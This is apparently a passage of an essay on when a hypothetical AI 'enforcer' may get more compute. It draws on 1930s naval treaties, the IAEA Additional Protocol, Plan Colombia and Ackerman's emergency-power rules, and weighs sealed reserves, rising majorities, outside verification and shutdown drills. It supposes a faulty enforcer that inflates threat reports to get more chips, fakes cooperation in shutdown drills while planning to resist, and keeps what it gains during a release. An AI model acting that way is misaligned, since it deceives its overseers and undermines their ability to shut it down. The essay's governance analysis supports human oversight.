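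Missile defence probably doesn't follow this pattern. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and 70 per cent of them hit, 30 missiles out of 100 get through, and 300 out of 1,000. The ship would need about 2,900 interceptors to let only 30 through in the larger attack, which is 29 times as many interceptors for ten times as many missiles. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that defenders could fill the sky with interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. They think defence against drone swarms might eventually benefit from growth, but are far from certain.

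These models are very simple. The cyberattack model assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides used similar AI tools, they might find the same flaws, which would help the defender. The attacker would benefit if software companies added flaws faster than the defender could find them.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm. It finds that states need few weapons to deter an attack when defence has a large advantage. An intermediate advantage for attackers is the worst case, because deterrence then takes many weapons and the wars that still happen are large. Pressure to raise an enforcer's ceiling would probably be strongest in that middle range too.

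### Reasons to refuse

Governments often misjudge their adversaries. In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. By September 1961, helped by satellite photographs, they had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The United States still built a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. It had other reasons too, but the programme had gained support while people still believed in the missile gap.

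Temporary increases can also outlast the threat. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015. *Permanent Emergency* describes how, shortly before the emergency powers were due to expire in 2017, parliament made several of them permanent, including powers to restrict people's movements without a warrant and to close places of worship by force of law. An enforcer could likewise find everyday uses for its emergency chips, which would make them harder to take back.

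A rule that allows increases whenever there is a serious threat would hardly be a limit. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman points out in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) that security services give political leaders daily reports of threats and always describe them as serious. He gives this as a reason to require an actual attack before a government can use emergency powers. Fear of foreign threats has already loosened limits on defence spending in Germany and Japan.

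When an enforcer supplies the threat reports, its request for more resources is also evidence that it may be faulty. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 enforcers, 50 are faulty, and every enforcer has a 10 per cent chance of facing a dangerous rival. The sound ones ask for more chips only when a rival exists, so 95 of them ask. The faulty ones always ask, so they make 50 of the 145 requests, or about a third.

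Suppose that doubling the ceiling adds 17 percentage points to the chance of stopping a real rival, as it did in year 4 of the model, but also adds 30 points to the chance that a faulty enforcer causes an equally bad disaster. Granting an average request then reduces the risk from rivals by about 12 points and increases the risk from the enforcer by about 10, so the two effects nearly cancel out.

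If outsiders first confirm that the rival exists, only 100 requests remain, and five of them come from faulty enforcers. Raising the ceiling then removes 17 points of risk and adds 1.5 points. The numbers are invented, but they show how much the case for raising it can depend on independent evidence.

### Escalator clauses for warships

The naval treaties of the 1930s contain the clearest historical rules for raising a limit when an outsider gets stronger. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit each country's tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy did not join that part of the agreement, so the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* included an escalator clause. If a member thought an outsider's new ships materially affected its security, it could announce how much more tonnage it needed, give its reasons and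 add that tonnage. The other two could then make proportionate increases.

A member could invoke the clause without the others agreeing that the threat was real. If Britain had enlarged its fleet because it feared France, Japan could have done the same without fearing France. The clause kept the three members' fleets in proportion, but it allowed all three to grow because one member was worried.

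The first use of the clause was modest. The U.S. State Department's *Retention of naval tonnage* lists correspondence from 1936 about keeping ships under this clause and another that allowed transfers between categories. Britain wanted to keep about 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap.

The United States, Britain and France signed the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* in March 1936, after Japan had left the negotiations. It limited battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to a calibre of 14 inches. If either Japan or Italy failed to accept the gun limit by 1 April 1937, it would automatically rise to 16 inches.

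Japan didn't accept the 14-inch limit on battleship guns, so it rose automatically to 16 inches, without anyone having to assess a threat. By then Britain had committed to 14-inch guns for its new battleships, while the United States could still switch to 16-inch guns. An automatic rule is hard to manipulate, but this one left Britain with smaller guns because it had acted first.

Raising the tonnage limit was harder. A member could do so only if a non-member authorised, built or acquired a ship that broke the limits. The member then had to state exactly what it planned and why, and consult the others about keeping the increase as small as possible. It could go ahead after three months. Each member still judged for itself how much its security required.

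By early 1938 there were rumours that Japan was building much larger battleships. A question in the House of Commons mentioned 43,000 tons (Hansard, 1938), while Time reported that the treaty powers had heard of 46,000-ton ships. On 5 February the three treaty powers asked Japan about its plans. In its note, which a newspaper printed under the heading *TEXT OF NOTES*, Britain asked for an answer by 20 February. Japan refused a week after the request. The foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament that Japan would not give the information or discuss future limits (Hansard, 1938).

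The governments disagreed about how to respond to such uncertain evidence. *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*, an American diplomatic report, describes a meeting in London soon afterwards. France said it had been unable to establish that Japan was building oversized ships, and warned that the first departure from the treaty would have grave consequences for it. British officials thought it was probably best to start the process at once and use the three-month wait for discussion.

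On 30 June the three governments raised the limit to 45,000 tons. Hansard records Duff Cooper, the minister in charge of the British navy, telling Parliament that this was more than Britain wanted but the lowest figure everyone could agree on. Britain said it would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being. An enforcer's founders should expect the same difficulty, because once the keyholders agree that some increase is necessary, the member with the largest demand may set the figure.

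The threat was real, and larger than rumoured. In November 1937 Japan had started building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns. Yet in April 1938 Japanese naval circles, quoted in the newspaper report *NAVY STRENGTH*, said that bigger foreign ships would compel Japan to build bigger ones too. An adversary can use another country's increase as an excuse for a build-up it has already begun. Outsiders who can't inspect its shipyards, or its data centres, will find it hard to tell an excuse from a real reaction.

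The clause worked fairly well. The members asked for information, waited, and replaced one limit with another instead of abandoning limits. But there was little time to test the new limit, because *NAVAL TREATY* reports that Britain renounced the treaty after war broke out in September 1939. Bigger battleships also weren't the best answer to the *Yamato*, which American carrier aircraft sank in 1945. And each navy belonged to a different country, so the members could still balance one another, but nothing would balance an increase for a single enforcer.

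### Inspectors in Iraq and soldiers in Colombia

The International Atomic Energy Agency gained new powers because it had missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991. Part of that programme was at Tuwaitha, a site the agency's inspectors had visited regularly. The agency first made fuller use of powers it believed it already had, such as taking environmental samples at declared sites. It needed the consent of governments for anything further.

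The Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement, went further. A country that accepts it has to report on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit places outside the declared nuclear sites, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples to test for tiny traces of nuclear material.

These powers closely matched the failure, since the inspectors had lacked access rather than money. If an AI enforcer missed a hidden laboratory because it couldn't read DNA orders, the right response would similarly be to let it read them. Doubling its chips would add risk without fixing the problem.

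The protocol applies only in countries that agree to it. More than 140 have brought it into force, but North Korea never has, and Iran stopped applying it in February 2021. So inspectors gained the least access in some of the countries that worried them most. An enforcer might not need anyone's consent to watch a country more closely, which would make the same increase more effective and more dangerous.

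Governments had underestimated Iraq in 1991, but they overestimated it 12 years later. In 2002 and 2003 the American and British governments said it had chemical and biological weapons and was reviving its nuclear programme. In March 2003 the agency told the UN Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion went ahead, and a long search afterwards found no stockpiles of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The inspectors, who could visit the sites, had come closer to the truth than the governments that wanted to act.

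The United States raised a limit on the number of people it could deploy in Colombia. In 2000 Congress agreed to fund Plan Colombia, a programme against the cocaine trade, but allowed no more than 500 American military personnel and 300 American contractors in the country. Some members feared being gradually drawn into another Vietnam. Congress later changed the limits to 400 of each, and in October 2004 it raised them to 800 military personnel and 600 contractors.

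The mission had grown before the limit rose, so a stronger enemy wasn't the only reason for the increase. In 2002 Congress had allowed Colombia to use American aid against guerrillas as well as drug traffickers, and by 2004 the Colombian army was conducting a major offensive against the guerrillas. Someone requesting more chips could similarly describe a new duty as a new danger, so keyholders should ask whether the adversary or the job has changed.

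The higher limit did not lead to a much larger deployment. American numbers stayed below it and later fell well short of it. But the limit on contractors covered only American citizens, so companies could add staff by hiring people of other nationalities. The precedent suggests that a modest increase to a specific number can work, at least when the people who set the limit also control the budget and can bring everyone home.

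### Limiting the adversary instead

Weakening a rival improves the enforcer's odds as much as strengthening the enforcer does. In year 4 of the contest model, the rival has 160 units and the enforcer 100. If *m* is 1, either cutting the rival to 40 or raising the enforcer to 400 would raise the enforcer's chance to 71 per cent, but the second option would require people to trust a system four times as strong.

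This favours controls on chips and data centres over a larger enforcer, especially if governments act early. Goertzel relied on the same idea. When asked how his AI Nanny could stop anyone from building something more intelligent while holding its own intelligence nearly constant, he compared the Nanny to a friendly, highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a roomful of chimpanzees. The comparison works only if every rival starts out far weaker than the Nanny and grows where the Nanny can see it.

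Controls are weakest against countries that refuse them, as the naval powers found with Japan. Other governments would then have to use force or sanctions, or accept the risk. Force might be safer than permanently raising the enforcer's ceiling if it could remove a particular data centre. It would be a poor choice against a nuclear-armed country, because the attack could start the war the enforcer was supposed to prevent.

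### A sealed reserve

The founders could set aside chips in advance and release them for a fixed period. They might keep 50,000 in a building with no power supply and no valid licences. In an emergency, keyholders could connect the power and issue licences that expire after 60 days. In the contest model, with *m* at 1, this would raise the enforcer's chance in year 4 from 38 to 48 per cent.

Turning on a reserve would be faster than buying and installing new chips. Its size would also be set in calm times, so nobody would have to bargain over it during a crisis. Inspectors could confirm between emergencies that the chips were still there and still unpowered. But the hardware would age, so the founders would need to replace it regularly without increasing its total computing power. The enforcer could also keep whatever it learned or built during the 60 days.

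The Roman Republic had a strict version of this rule. As Ackerman explains, the consuls could appoint a dictator with sweeping military and police powers, but could not appoint themselves. The term was six months, and nobody could extend it. Rome appointed about 90 dictators over 300 years, and none of them broke the time limit. Both rules could apply to an enforcer's reserve, with the enforcer never able to open it and nobody able to renew a release.

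A release that can't be renewed might end while the danger is still growing. Ackerman makes this criticism of Poland's constitution, which allows an emergency of up to 90 days and a single extension of 60. He argues that officials will be tempted to ignore a law that requires an emergency to end while the threat continues. He would allow renewals but make each one harder to get.

### Larger majorities for each renewal

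Under Ackerman's plan, a government could use emergency powers on its own for a week or two after a major terrorist attack. A simple majority of the legislature could then approve them for two or three months. The next two-month renewal would need 60 per cent of the votes, the one after that 70 per cent, and every later one 80 per cent. He expected governments to use their powers more carefully if they knew they would soon need votes from the opposition.

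The plan would remove unnecessary emergency powers fairly quickly. Suppose 15 keyholders vote independently on an enforcer's extra chips. Each has a 90 per cent chance of voting for the chips while a threat is real, and a 60 per cent chance once it has faded. The required majority would rise from 8 votes to 9, then 11, then 12.

| Rule for four votes in a row | Extra chips survive while the threat is real | Extra chips survive after it has faded |
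|---|---|---|
| Simple majority each time | More than 99% | 38% |
| Ackerman's rising majorities | 93% | 1% |

The drawback is a 7 per cent chance that the enforcer loses the chips while it still needs them. Independence matters here too, because countries that always vote together could make the rule ineffective. South Africa requires a 60 per cent vote in parliament for renewals after the first, but when Ackerman was writing, the governing party held 266 of the 400 seats and could have reached that threshold alone.

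Ackerman also wanted the opposition to have a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, with immediate access to all documents. Similarly, the governments that voted against raising an enforcer's ceiling could choose most of the inspectors who watch the additional chips. Those governments would have the strongest motive to notice if the enforcer used the chips for something else.

His requirement of an actual attack is less suitable here. He wrote it for terrorism, which he thought did not threaten the survival of Western democracies, and he accepted that a government fighting for survival might need much broader powers. The first attack with a pandemic virus or by a rival superintelligence could do irreversible harm. The founders might instead require a physical discovery, such as an undeclared data centre that inspectors from several countries have entered, because that is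 much harder to fake than a secret intelligence report.

Merely having an emergency procedure also has a downside. Ackerman admits that officials may start to use it for moderate crises. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, replied to him by warning about the growing talk of leaving the constitution behind in times of danger.

Some evidence suggests that stronger emergency powers don't necessarily protect people better. About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared these provisions and found that natural disasters of similar severity killed more people in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater advantages during an emergency. Basic rights also suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency. They found it most plausible that governments use disasters as a pretext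 to gain power.

Those countries may differ in other ways that their statistics don't capture, and an earthquake isn't an adversary, so the finding is of little help in working out how to defeat a rival AI. It is still a reason not to assume that an authority with more power in an emergency will use that power to deal with the emergency.

### A second enforcer

Governments could also build a new enforcer for the new threat and leave the old one as it is. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* mentions a version that uses several AI systems with separate goals, such as preventing biological attacks and stopping the deployment of unsafe AI. The new enforcer could have its own sensors and staff, and an expiry date tied to the new threat.

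Two enforcers with 100,000 chips each might be as useful against a rival as one with 200,000, if they cooperated well. If one turned out to be faulty, the other could oppose it. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of a serious fault, the chance that both are faulty is only 0.25 per cent, but the chance that at least one is faulty rises to almost 10 per cent. A second enforcer is therefore an improvement only if a sound one can usually contain a faulty one. Enforcers that share a design or training data might also fail together.

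Engineers would also need to build and test the new system, and rushing either in an emergency would be risky. The old enforcer would have to accept a comparable AI, although one of its duties is to prevent such AIs. The founding law would need to allow this exception from the start, or the enforcer could treat its backup as a rival.

### When an increase would be defensible

An increase would be easiest to defend if people other than the enforcer could check each part of the case for it.

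| Condition | Who would have to verify it |
|---|---|
| A rival exists and is growing | Inspectors and national intelligence services, using evidence that the enforcer did not supply |
| This particular ceiling is what holds the enforcer back | Outside engineers, by testing whether more chips, sensors or data would have changed the result in past cases |
| Governments can't limit the rival in time | The governments that would impose the controls, with their reasons in writing |
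| The increase is large enough to matter and no larger | At least two teams of analysts with separate models of the conflict |
| People could still shut down the larger enforcer | The crews who control its power and licences, through regular drills |
| The increase will end | Keyholders who can let the licences expire, and inspectors who can confirm that the chips have stopped |

Drills would provide the weakest evidence of these, because an enforcer that planned to resist a shutdown would have good reason to cooperate in a practice one. Engineers would also have to estimate what the enforcer could do with the additional chips before it had them. If their estimates differed widely, the keyholders could release the chips in stages of 10,000 and test the shutdown after each stage, although a fast-growing rival might not leave time for that.

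Governments might meet every condition except the first, because the enforcer had reported signs of a rival that nobody else could find. The least risky way to act on such a report is a small, non-renewable release of chips from a sealed reserve, which gives the enforcer some extra compute while inspectors keep looking. If they still found nothing after the 60 days, the chips would shut down, and the enforcer would need new evidence before anyone considered another release.

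None of this helps if the only enforcer strong enough to stop the rival is also too strong for people to shut down. Keyholders would then need much better evidence of the enforcer's reliability than when they first set the ceiling, and would have to gather it before the rival appeared.
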